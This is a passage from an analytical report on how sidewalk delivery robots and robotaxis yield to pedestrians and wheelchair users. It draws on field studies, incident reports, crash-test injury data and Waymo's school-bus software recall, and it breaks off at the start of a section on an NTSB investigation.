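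Negotiation often failed because people could not tell why a robot had stopped. One person assumed that a robot with nothing in its way had stopped because it had seen them. Another offered to move out of the way of a robot that kept turning back and forth. When the light turned green at a crossing, a pedestrian beside a waiting robot asked, "Are you waiting for me to move?"

Drivers had similar trouble. The robots usually gave themselves the lowest priority at intersections and waited until no vehicles were near, but this caution looked like a request to cross, which delayed drivers. In one video, three of five drivers came to a full stop for a robot that showed no sign of crossing. Another driver backed up, believing the car was blocking the robot. One robot stopped on a crosswalk for one vehicle and blocked another, whose driver shouted at it.

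Six pedestrians deliberately stepped in front of a robot to see what it would do, including one who pretended to tie a shoelace. Their behavior is a mild version of what the crossing game predicts when people know that a machine will stop.

Commenters were kinder to the robots than the encounters might suggest. Of 207 comments about helping the robots, 204 were supportive or sympathetic. Only two people wrote that the robot should have given way to the woman on the scooter. But the commenters were watching from elsewhere, and the robot had not delayed them.

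Selection affects the videos as well as the comments. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 encounters are awkward, and that people post one in ten of the awkward ones and one in a thousand of the rest. They would post 10 awkward encounters and about 10 ordinary ones, so a problem that occurs in 1% of encounters would appear in about half the videos. Yu and colleagues increased the imbalance by searching for "delivery robot" together with "lost" or "why." This was a sensible way to find breakdowns in communication, as they intended, but it means the videos can't be used to estimate how common breakdowns are.

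The bias can also hide problems, since people who mistreat robots may be less likely to post the evidence, as Yu and colleagues point out. The videos in their study show two people pretending to kick a robot, while the Pittsburgh pilot recorded seven actual kickings. Most TikTok users in the United States are between 18 and 34, so children and older people probably appear less often in the videos than on sidewalks.

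### Who did the adjusting

Online posts show only the encounters people choose to share, but an observer can record every encounter at one place. Marohn (2025) did this for *Navigating Shared Space*, recording 25 encounters between pedestrians and Serve Robotics robots in West Hollywood, California. Eleven people veered, five stopped or slowed, and nine did neither.

| Pedestrian's response | People out of 25 |
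|---|---|
| Veered less than 1 meter | 5 |
| Veered 1 to 3 meters | 4 |
| Veered more than 3 meters | 2 |
| Stopped or slowed | 5 |
| No noticeable change | 9 |

In Marohn's count, 16 of 25 people (64%) adjusted. Marohn elsewhere gives 64% as the share who reacted neutrally, which contradicts the count. Even if the 25 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Marohn also reports stronger reactions to faster robots and on narrow sidewalks, but each of these comparisons depends on a handful of encounters.

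The count doesn't include what the robots did. When a person veered half a meter, the robot may or may not have moved aside too. People also veer for each other, so some of the 16 might have done the same for a human courier. To measure the robots' effect, an observer would have to record both parties' movements and compare them with ordinary meetings between pedestrians on the same sidewalk.

Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, recorded five days of video at ten sites at Northern Arizona University, where Starship robots delivered meals and drinks. They measured how close each encounter came to a collision by its post-encroachment time, which is the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. A shorter time means a closer call. For example, if a cyclist reaches a spot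 one second after a robot leaves it, the post-encroachment time is one second.

The more serious conflicts clustered where paths crossed and on narrow paths with no markings to show who should go where. Conflicts tended to be more severe when the robot cut across a person's intended route, and the pedestrian or cyclist was often the one to take evasive action.

Post-encroachment time is a good measure of danger but a poor measure of yielding. If a pedestrian sees the robot early, stops, and reaches the shared spot four seconds after the robot has left, the encounter looks safe even though the pedestrian did all the waiting. A robot that always went first could therefore score well if people learned to stop for it in time.

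The campus researchers also asked people how comfortable they were with having to dodge a robot. Those who had previously changed their path because of one were less comfortable, while frequent users of robot delivery tended to be more comfortable. A company that surveyed only its customers would therefore tend to overestimate how comfortable pedestrians are with dodging robots.

Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, followed commercial delivery robots in Seoul for a week in each of two districts, where the robots had been operating for over a year. People consistently gave way, while the robots rarely moved first to avoid anyone. Instead, the robots sounded a car horn or played the polite recorded request in the paper's title. Cheon and Shin call their findings partial and give no counts, but they observed for full days, which makes a novelty effect less likely.

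The robots honked only when a person blocked the way, not at boxes, banners, dogs or other delivery robots. It makes sense to signal only to someone who can respond, but a planner designed as if everyone can respond will also honk at someone with a walking frame. The disabled interviewees had wanted robots to announce themselves, and one would have liked to hear "excuse me." Such a message is a courteous warning if the robot then moves aside, but a demand to yield if it waits for the person to clear the path.

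The busier district, with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, had more near-collisions. People there walked fast, often while on the phone, and seldom looked down at the robot, which was about knee-high. Many near-collisions ended with a last-moment dodge. In the quieter district, people had time to stop and look.

People may even adjust to a robot that has no delivery to make. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of two types of cleaning robot at a European airport. In one clip, a robot stopped right in front of a couple and a mother with a child. If it had kept going, it could probably have been out of their way before they arrived. They stopped too, waited a few seconds and started around it, but then the robot set off into the mother's new path. She had to pull the child along almost at a run to get past.

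The robot stopped as if to yield, but started moving again as soon as the others did. In another clip, three people in a café queue moved apart to let a robot through. It stayed where it was, then turned and went around the queue, and one of them had to move again. Brown and colleagues chose their clips to illustrate such problems and say that the robots moved without trouble much of the time. The clips do show that people can have to adjust to a robot even without a delivery deadline, simply because it fails to take account of how they have already moved.

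None of these field studies took place in a hospital, so they can't show whether staff or patients make room for a robot with an urgent load, or whether they would if they knew what it was carrying.

### The deadline nobody can see

Bystanders often guess that a robot is in a hurry. When the vacuum tube blocked the robot in Pittsburgh, a woman said, "I bet someone is missing their delivery." She was almost certainly wrong, but passersby could not tell real deliveries from simulated ones. The pilot had only 9 real orders and about 1,400 simulated ones, in which the robot traveled empty so researchers could see how people reacted.

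The Pittsburgh observations therefore provide very little evidence about robots under time pressure. They show what people do around a small robot that stops readily and has almost no customers. An operator might still have wanted to finish the simulated trips on time, but observers on the sidewalk could not have seen that either.

In Seoul, where the robots served real customers, they stopped and honked often during the lunch hour but moved smoothly at quieter times. Lunch orders may have made the robots pushier, or the robots may have had the same settings all day and met more people at noon. Observers can't tell which explanation is right because orders and crowds peak at the same time.

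The people around the robots were also in more of a hurry at noon. Office workers on their way to lunch tended to see the robots as a nuisance, while those coming back were more likely to find them endearing. Some bystanders wanted the robots to go faster. Construction workers joked that the food would spoil, and a woman handing out flyers told one robot to hurry up. A restaurant owner felt uneasy around human couriers because they were so visibly rushed. Robots don't show their deadlines in this way, which may make them more pleasant to have around but also makes them harder to study.

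Even when a robot clearly pushes through a gap, only the company's records could show whether the cause was a setting, a perception fault or a remote operator. Those records would need to include the promised delivery time, the planner's settings and who or what was controlling the robot at that moment.

Researchers could partly test this without those records. The Seoul robots returned to their docking stations after each delivery, so researchers could compare how the same robots behave on the same stretch of sidewalk when carrying food and when returning empty. If pedestrians adjusted in 64% of encounters on the way out and 50% on the return trip, researchers would need roughly 190 encounters in each direction to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to compare trips with similar crowds and check whether another order was already waiting at the station. If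 they found no difference, the cargo probably wasn't affecting how the robots yielded, but the company might still have tuned every trip for speed.

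## Incident reports from sidewalk robots

When a sidewalk robot hurts someone or appears in a widely shared video, the company often has to explain the robot's behavior, and police, reporters or lawyers may check that explanation against other evidence. Incident reports are therefore among the few public sources on what causes these robots to behave as they do.

A robot that hit somebody was not necessarily in a hurry. In the cases below, time pressure counts as documented only if a record shows that a deadline, a target or an instruction to hurry affected what the robot did. It counts as plausible if there is no such record but someone made a choice that would have saved time. Otherwise, it counts as unsupported.

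### A robot on the curb ramp

On October 21, 2019, Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street. A Starship robot was on the curb ramp on the far side. In an essay excerpted by NCDJ, a center for disability journalism, Ackerman writes that the robot did not cross with the other pedestrians and did not move when she reached the curb as the walk signal was ending. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. She climbed the curb beside the ramp, which causes a painful jolt and can leave her wheelchair stuck halfway up.

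Ackerman posted about the encounter that afternoon, and the university paused testing less than two hours later. Starship apologized the next day, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Starship's spokesman said robots should wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that intersection.

That evening, after reviewing the robot's camera footage, the company issued a new statement without the apology. The company now said it was glad that Ackerman had managed to travel "past the robot without stopping," according to The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident* (2019). Ackerman replied that she had moved to the side when she saw the robot and had reached the sidewalk partly over the sloped edge of the curb. She said that by "trapped" she meant she had had to change her path, and that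 how long it took didn't matter because the robot should not have been there.

Ackerman and Starship agree that the robot stood in the wrong place and that she got past it, but they disagree about whether it held her up in the street. She did not explicitly say in her original posts that she had been stuck in moving traffic, but she wrote in the essay that the light had changed. Starship's statement addresses whether she stopped but doesn't mention the light. Even if she never stopped, the robot did not yield, because she had to leave the ramp and go over the curb.

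There is no evidence that the robot was short of time. It was making test trips before the service had a launch date, and it stayed still while other pedestrians crossed. Waiting two meters farther back would have added about a second to its trip at its usual pace. Ackerman was the one short of time, because the walk signal was ending, and that made a stationary robot dangerous.

Testing resumed that Friday, Moss reports in *Food robot testing has resumed*. Starship had changed the robots' routes to leave extra space at crosswalks, according to CBS News' *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus*. This should help with robots that wait in the wrong place, but not with the problem Heather Tomko had on the same Monday as Ackerman's incident. Tomko, who also uses a wheelchair, was stuck behind a robot in the middle of the sidewalk. A third wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said a Starship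 robot had blocked her on a sidewalk earlier that month, according to The Spoon.

A robot that stops and waits can confuse someone who can't see what it is doing. Girma (2020), a deafblind author, describes a robot that stopped about a foot from her guide dog's nose. She stood still, hoping it would recognize a pedestrian and roll away, but it didn't move.

### A fail-safe stop in West Hollywood

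On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and uses crutches for short distances, was riding his mobility scooter home from a medical procedure in West Hollywood. He began filming a Serve Robotics robot that, by his account, had nearly bumped into him. In Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*, Chaney says the robot kept blocking him. When he got past, it cut in front of him and stopped. His scooter hit the back of it, and then the robot backed into him.

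Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* gives Serve's explanation. The company said that the robot's system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and yielding to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way." The robot then sensed a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, which Serve calls its fail-safe state. Chaney, who was accelerating to get around the robot, ran into it.

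Serve denies that the robot reversed, according to Suggest. Chaney said the swerving "just seemed really intentional," while Serve describes it as a failed attempt to let him through. Both descriptions could fit the same movements. If a robot moves right because it predicts that a person will go left, but the person also goes right, the robot ends up in the way. If both then correct at once, they block each other again, like two pedestrians who keep dodging to the same side.

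The stop made matters worse because of where it happened. Stopping protects someone in front of a robot but can endanger someone close behind. The formula described earlier for a safe gap between two cars gives a rough idea of the distance needed. Suppose a scooter is moving at 1.5 meters per second, and its rider takes one second to react, might speed up slightly in that time, and then brakes at 1.5 meters per second squared. Behind a robot that can stop almost instantly, the scooter needs a gap of about three meters, so a robot that cuts in closer than that and stops leaves the rider too little room.

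Here too, the evidence doesn't show that the robot was short of time. Nobody has produced a delivery time or a speed setting for that trip, and Serve says the robot was trying to give way. Serve has a reason to prefer that account, since a failed attempt to yield sounds better than a robot forcing its way through. But the account also amounts to an admission that the safety system caused the obstruction.

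Chaney said his scooter had malfunctioned since the collision. Online commenters accused him of staging it for money, and he received death threats. He said he did not want to sue and asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. The company promised a council and technical improvements, according to Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*. By summer 2026, Serve had a senior manager for accessibility, Michele Lee, who uses a wheelchair. In *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone*, Lee describes testing new sounds and lights on the robots and using their data to find broken curb ramps.

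### What companies promise a wheelchair user

After the Pittsburgh incident, Starship changed where its robots wait. Serve Robotics makes a broader promise in *Our commitments to accessibility*. The company says its robots recognize wheelchairs and other mobility aids, and will yield or pull off the sidewalk "rather than requiring anyone ..."

In New York Review of Architecture's *Waymo Money, Waymo Problems* (2025), the writer Joanne McNeil asked Zach Rash, a cofounder of Coco Robotics, what the company's robot would do if a wheelchair user needed the full width of the sidewalk. Rash said the robot would move out of the way, and that if it couldn't, a remote operator would take over, turn it around and find the next opening where it fit.

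This would be yielding fully, because the wheelchair user would not have to adjust. Suppose the nearest driveway is 20 meters behind the robot, the operator responds in 10 seconds, and the robot travels at 1.5 meters per second. The wheelchair user, following at 1 meter per second, waits only about 10 seconds for the operator. The robot has to go back, wait for them to pass and return, so the delivery loses more than 40 seconds. An operator with a queue of late orders would have a reason to skip the procedure and hope that the wheelchair user finds a way around.

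McNeil had followed a Coco robot that headed straight for a woman until she stepped aside, then braked abruptly in front of a man, who skipped to the right to get past. Rash did not dispute this but maintained that the robots always yield. "If they yield to us, we'll go," he said. "Otherwise, we'll sit there forever." On this view, a robot has yielded if it slows down and does not hit anyone, even if the person has to move out of its way.

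That definition suits a company that wants to keep its deliveries moving, although no evidence shows that the robot McNeil followed was late. Rash was speaking in August 2025, when people still drove Coco's robots remotely. The newer model drives itself, so its software may have to recognize that a wheelchair needs the whole sidewalk before anyone turns the robot around.

### A reversing robot in Arizona

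Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, waited for a Starship robot to go by and then walked behind it. The robot reversed and knocked her down.

404 Media's early coverage, *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, says only that the incident happened "last September," which leaves the year unclear. The police report by Van Buhler (2023) gives the date as September 22, 2023.

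The report includes a colleague's description of the security video, which begins shortly before 8:14 a.m. The robot was heading west on a sidewalk that crosses the garage's entrance and exit. As a car tried to enter the garage, the robot went forward about four feet, stopped suddenly and backed up to where it had started. Someone walked in front of it while it stood still. Then the robot set off west again as Perez walked northeast. It reversed into her when she was almost directly behind it, and kept reversing as she fell on her back.

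The robot moved forward several feet, then reversed toward Perez again while she lay on the ground, but stopped before reaching her. It then continued west, stopping and starting, and a car entering the garage nearly hit it.

Van Buhler saw a fresh cut about four inches long on Perez's arm and noted that she had lower back pain and trouble walking. Perez later said in a lawsuit that she had a spinal fracture, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). A Starship representative asked the police for her details to offer her insurance information and promotional codes.

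The company later said the robot had touched a pedestrian "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle," Futurism reports. The video supports this explanation for the first reversal, but not for the one that injured Perez. Van Buhler saw no vehicle trying to enter at that moment and nothing else in front of the robot. The robot may have detected a car outside the camera's view or falsely detected one. Its sensor data could show which. KYMA says Starship gave the police the robot's footage, but the police report records only a promise to provide it.

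Perez sued in July 2026. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), the complaint blames defective software and sensors, and also names an unidentified remote operator. It alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot backward into her, which leaves open whether a person or software was driving.

Neither version gives evidence that the robot was under time pressure. The police report doesn't establish whether it was carrying an order, and backing away from a car loses time. If Starship's explanation is right, the robot gave way to a car by moving into a space where a person had just stepped. A rule for giving way to one party has to include a check that the space the robot moves into is empty.

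### A cyclist in Jersey City

Conor Shannon was cycling home on October 22, 2025, when he collided with an Avride robot in a bike lane on Varick Street. Avride makes robots that deliver Uber Eats orders. In the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee*, Shannon says that a cooler-sized object appeared right in front of him. He went over the handlebars, lost consciousness, and had a concussion and a broken collarbone.

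Shannon remembers little, so the main account of the robot's behavior comes from a witness, Sarah Ahern. She saw it pull into the street, directly into his path. She says in News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026) that the robot's eyes blinked soon afterward, and it tried to turn and "finish its delivery." She blocked it with her leg and photographed it before it left.

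Avride has acknowledged the collision but declined to discuss it, citing the legal dispute. It says it programs its fleet to follow traffic laws. According to KFYO, a spokesperson had earlier said the robots are not technically pedestrians and must give way to everyone else, including cyclists. If Ahern's account is right, the robot broke that rule.

News 12 reported in May 2026 that Shannon was suing Uber and Avride, but his lawyer told Newsweek later that week that the suit had not yet been filed. In July, The New York Sun still described Shannon as planning to sue. No court has yet tested his claims.

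Ahern's remark about finishing the delivery comes closer than any other witness account in these cases to describing a robot in a hurry, but it describes what the robot did after the crash. A planner that no longer detects an obstacle will resume its route whether the robot is early, late or has no order to deliver, so resuming the route doesn't show that the robot was hurrying. "Hit-and-run" also reads too much into the robot's behavior, because it implies that the robot knew it had hurt someone.

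It is harder to tell whether time pressure led the robot to move into the bike lane. A planner that heavily penalizes delay would accept smaller gaps in traffic, but a robot that failed to see the bicycle or misjudged its speed would move the same way. Without the robot's data, time pressure is a possible but unsupported explanation.

A cyclist has little chance to correct the robot's mistake. A rider going 15 miles per hour covers nearly seven meters in a one-second reaction time. At 5 miles per hour, Avride's stated top speed, a robot crosses a 1.5-meter lane in 0.7 seconds.

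Shannon's lawyer suggested this might be the first reported case of a delivery robot seriously injuring someone. Perez's fall came two years earlier. Another cyclist says an Avride robot injured him in Austin in September 2024, and he claims in his lawsuit that it "negligently crossed into the Plaintiff's path" (Hoodline, 2025). Ahern and the Austin cyclist describe similar robot movements. Avride should be able to check whether the robots shared a fault, which the similarity alone doesn't prove.

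### The same damage from different causes

In March 2026, two delivery robots crashed through the glass of Chicago bus shelters within two days, injuring no one. The crashes looked alike on video, but the companies gave different explanations, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026).

A Serve robot crashed first, at about 4 p.m. on March 22. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said three sensors had failed at once. The robot's video showed the glass was hard to see. Kashani compared the company's approach to layers of Swiss cheese, where one layer covers the holes in another.

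Layers of protection work well only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three sensors misses an obstacle one time in 100. If the misses are independent, all three miss it one time in a million. But if very clean glass makes each sensor miss half the time, all three miss it one time in eight, even if their misses are otherwise independent. Vijay Kumar, the University of Pennsylvania's engineering dean, noted that winter dirt makes shelter glass easier to detect and that rain can make it transparent again.

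Coco's robot crashed into the glass of a shelter at about 8:30 a.m. on March 24. Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction." Dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and a remote operator had decided to avoid one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter.

The evidence from the Serve crash does not support time pressure as a cause, because a robot that cannot detect glass would hit it even on a relaxed schedule. Time pressure is a plausible cause of the Coco crash, since the operator may have chosen the route through a space where people wait for buses as a shortcut. An obstruction on the sidewalk or a poor video picture could also explain that choice. Coco has mentioned only visibility and judgment, not a target or a late order.

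Each company's fix matched its explanation. Serve changed its software so that robots slow down near bus shelters, which makes each trip slightly longer. Coco told its operators never to drive through shelters and gave them more training. If the operator had been trying to save time, the new rule would rule out that shortcut, but operators would still have a reason to take others.

In a more serious crash in Tallinn on October 26, 2026, a Starship robot entered a crosswalk against a red light, a perception fault that could easily be mistaken for impatience. A city bus braked sharply and hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports nine people hurt, while the transport company said up to nine.

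Starship said that its delivery robot went on red because the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the signals lined up made it misread the signal, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The transport company said that the robot left before the police arrived. Starship said its data showed that the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. It routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. Again, nothing suggests that the robot was short of time, whereas a person who goes on red is usually in a hurry or not paying attention.

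A group of Coco robots crowded a Chicago sidewalk on August 31, 2026. The company blamed a deployment error that made several of them reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Crowding is therefore not necessarily a sign of rushing.

### How speed and weight affect injuries

Crash tests only partly support the suggestion in Starship's phrase "extremely low speed" that a slow collision can't do much harm. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) ran a wheeled robot into two dummies at a Swiss car-testing center. One dummy represented a 15-kilogram child aged three to five, and the other an average-sized man. The robot weighed 60 kilograms empty and 133 with a dummy passenger.

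| Speed at impact | Child's head: injury score | Child's chest: chance of serious injury | Man's shin: chance of fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s (2.2 mph) | 10 | Not significant | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s (3.3 mph) | 44 | Not significant | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s (6.9 mph) | 549 | 32% at 60 kg, 51% at 133 kg | 33.2% |

The head score measures how strongly the head accelerates within 15 milliseconds, and car-safety testers treat 500 as the limit. At the highest speed, the child's head score exceeded that limit, with a 14% chance of serious injury.

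The relevant speed is the one at which the robot and the pedestrian approach each other. For a robot traveling at 1.5 meters per second and an adult walking toward it at 1.6, that is 3.1 meters per second. This speed can therefore reach the most dangerous level in the table even when the robot drives at an ordinary pace, especially if the pedestrian is rushing.

Weight made less difference to the head than one might expect. In the collision model that Paez-Granados and Billard fitted to their tests, the relevant quantity is a combined mass

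*m* = 1 / (1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ)

where *m*ᵣ is the mass of the robot and *m*ₕ the mass of the head. With a child's head of 2.7 kilograms, the combined mass is 2.4 kilograms for a 20-kilogram robot, 2.6 for a 60-kilogram robot and 2.65 for a 133-kilogram one. Once the robot is much heavier than the head, more weight adds almost nothing. The chest results do show a higher risk with the heavier robot.

A company that wants faster deliveries can change its robots' speed more easily than their weight. Raising the speed from 1.0 to 1.5 meters per second saves nearly three minutes over 500 meters. In the tests, the same change nearly doubled the chance that a robot would break a man's shin when it hit him. Fractures on the sidewalk may not rise by the same proportion, because speed may also change how often robots hit people. Paez-Granados and Billard found that soft material can reduce the harm without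 slowing the robot. In their simulations, a rubber surface cut the peak acceleration of a child's head by up to 82%.

Falls are different because the person also hits the ground, which would probably have caused a serious head injury in one of three adult falls and in 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy. A slower collision did not reliably prevent such injuries. The tests can't measure how often a collision would make a real person fall, since a dummy doesn't try to keep its balance. Paez-Granados and Billard point out that a healthy young person might recover where an older person with limited mobility would not. A robot's low speed is therefore only limited reassurance for someone Perez's age.

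The estimates are rough in other ways. There were only 19 impacts, and the robot struck with a flat nylon plate, not the body of a delivery robot. Because data on injured children are so scarce, the injury probabilities for the child dummy are scaled from adult figures. The 60-kilogram test robot weighs nearly as much as Avride's, which is about 150 pounds (68 kilograms), but considerably more than Starship's. Shin fractures are also more common in older people. Paez-Granados and Billard put the risk for people over 70 at 1.68 times the usual figure for men and 1.89 times for women.

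### What nobody counts

These cases don't show how often robots hurt or obstruct people. That would require a count of incidents and a count of trips or encounters, and the public usually has neither. No U.S. federal agency appears to collect reports on sidewalk robots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). The federal consumer-safety regulator suggested asking the highway-safety regulator, which replied that a sidewalk robot is not a motor vehicle.

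An Avride robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind in Philadelphia. She says it kept coming at her once or twice more, while Avride describes "minor contact" during a turn the robot had already begun. She had only a scratch, but reporting the incident took her about ten phone calls and half a day. Pennsylvania's transportation department said hers was the first such incident anyone had officially reported in the state. Avride told the Inquirer that it has no public figures for incidents or complaints.

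When companies do give totals, the numbers depend on what they count. After the Chicago crash, Serve said that its robots had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident." Chaney's collision took place in September 2025, so Serve evidently did not consider it serious. Coco said that its crash was the first of its kind in more than a million miles. One event in a million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 40 million miles to one in 180,000. Coco's figure also does not cover cases in which robots block wheelchair users, since those are a different kind of incident.

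Complaints can overstate how often robots cause trouble. A Chicago resident's petition against the robots has drawn more than 1,000 entries in its "incidents" field, in a city with about 100 robots. People who sign such a petition are more likely than others to report trouble, and one person can report several times. The city has since added its own complaint category, which may eventually give a better count, but it will still depend on who chooses to complain.

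Case reports also can't show whether time pressure makes incidents more likely, even if a company confirms that a robot was late. Suppose 30% of trips run late. If 30% of collisions happen on late trips, lateness makes no difference, but if 60% do, a late trip is 3.5 times as likely to end in a collision as an on-time one. Only the companies have the records to work out both percentages.

Which cases become known depends on publicity. Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views. Perez's case became public only after a news outlet asked for police records. Tomko's trouble with a robot was newsworthy because Ackerman's posts had drawn reporters to the subject that same afternoon. If a wheelchair user sees a robot in a narrow stretch ahead and turns back, even the company's logs may not record it, because the robot never came close enough to register a conflict.

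## Robotaxis at crosswalks and school buses

Robotaxi companies must report crashes to a federal regulator, but they don't have to report when a car drives past someone waiting to cross. The best-known evidence about those encounters comes from Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist who filmed Waymo cars at a marked crosswalk on his way to work.

In a December 2024 column quoted in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, Fowler describes stepping into a crosswalk and waiting to see whether an approaching Waymo would stop. The cars often drove past, even when Fowler was stuck on a small median. In one week, Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to yield.

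The recordings come from a single crosswalk on a road with a 35 mph speed limit. Pixel Envy points out that many human drivers seem to have driven through it too. Someone would have to count how many Waymo cars and how many human drivers stopped for the same pedestrian to find out whether Waymo's cars were worse.

Waymo answered that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross. This makes sense at a corner where people stand talking or waiting for a bus. But a careful pedestrian on a fast road gives few such signs, because they are waiting for the car to slow down first. At 35 miles per hour, a car that responds in half a second and brakes gently, at 3 meters per second squared, needs about 49 meters to stop, so its software must decide about three seconds before the car would reach the crosswalk. If the pedestrian is still hesitating then, the car keeps going, and the pedestrian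 has a reason to hesitate longer next time. In the crossing game described earlier, frail people need the most evidence that a vehicle will yield, so they may show the fewest signs that they intend to cross.

There is also a legal objection, because California requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian who is crossing in a marked crosswalk, no matter how determined the pedestrian looks. Someone already on the stripes has a much stronger claim than someone standing on the curb or a median, who may not count as crossing yet.

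The recordings don't show why the cars kept going. Yielding only to people who clearly intend to cross saves time, because the car doesn't stop for those who turn out not to cross. Time pressure is therefore a plausible cause, but no public record confirms it.

### "Confidently assertive"

In 2025, Waymo said it was making its cars less hesitant. That June, SFist's summary of a San Francisco Chronicle article described cars that started rolling forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Many human drivers do this, though it is technically against the rules. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting the changes, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness."

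Bindley (2025) collected more examples in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. A Waymo waiting at a crosswalk started to accelerate as soon as Marc Schreiber had walked past the front of the car. Another Waymo set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. These are anecdotes from people who noticed something odd, so they can't show how often the cars drive like this.

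Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive." Ludwick said this was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, argued to the Chronicle that an assertive driver is also more predictable because it does what other people on the road expect. Waymo said its data showed that the changes had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen that data.

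The argument about predictability has some support from sidewalks, where drivers mistook a cautious robot for one waiting to cross. But it applies best to people who can react quickly. Suppose a pedestrian has one 3.5-meter lane left to cross when the car starts to roll. An adult walking at 1.4 meters per second needs another 2.5 seconds to reach the curb, and someone with a walking frame, at half a meter per second, needs 7. An early start saves the car the most time when the pedestrian is slowest. Pedestrians in that last lane are already out of the car's path, so the danger to them is small unless they turn back for something they dropped. A child following a few steps behind is in more danger.

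Riders noticed the difference too. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them for trips downtown because they got stuck, and now takes them there. A company that wants more riders has a commercial reason to value that. Margines also told the Chronicle that people would arrive a bit sooner. Waymo changed how its cars drive partly to save time, so time pressure on the fleet as a whole is documented. No record shows that this pressure affected a particular encounter with a pedestrian.

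### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a hinged stop sign called a stop arm. In Texas, drivers approaching the bus must stop and remain stopped. Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped but then drove on too soon.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street toward the right side of a stopped school bus. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA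 thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which also reports six in Atlanta. By January 2026 the Austin count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026). In Government Technology, the district described a recording in which a student crossed in front of a Waymo, and moments later the car drove past the bus while the student was still in the road.

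Austin's buses carry cameras that record drivers who pass them, whereas the Atlanta reports depended on somebody noticing, so Austin's higher total doesn't mean that the cars behaved worse there. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, explains this difference in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. According to its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release that most of the fleet received in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car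 drove on to clear the path.

The car therefore had two conflicting ways to yield. It could stay still for the children or get out of the way of the bus, and it made way for the bus even though the bus wasn't waiting to move. The remedy stops the software from putting clearing the way for the bus above staying still for the children. In a rulebook like those described earlier, this would mean giving the rule against blocking others a lower priority.

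Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all the affected cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, the last from November 14, and of no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, every car had the new software by the time Waymo filed the recall, and the company believed the software made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin district had told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made updates. The district asked the company to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused.

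### A wrong answer from a remote operator

The passings continued into 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them, has published a preliminary account of one that happened on January 12.

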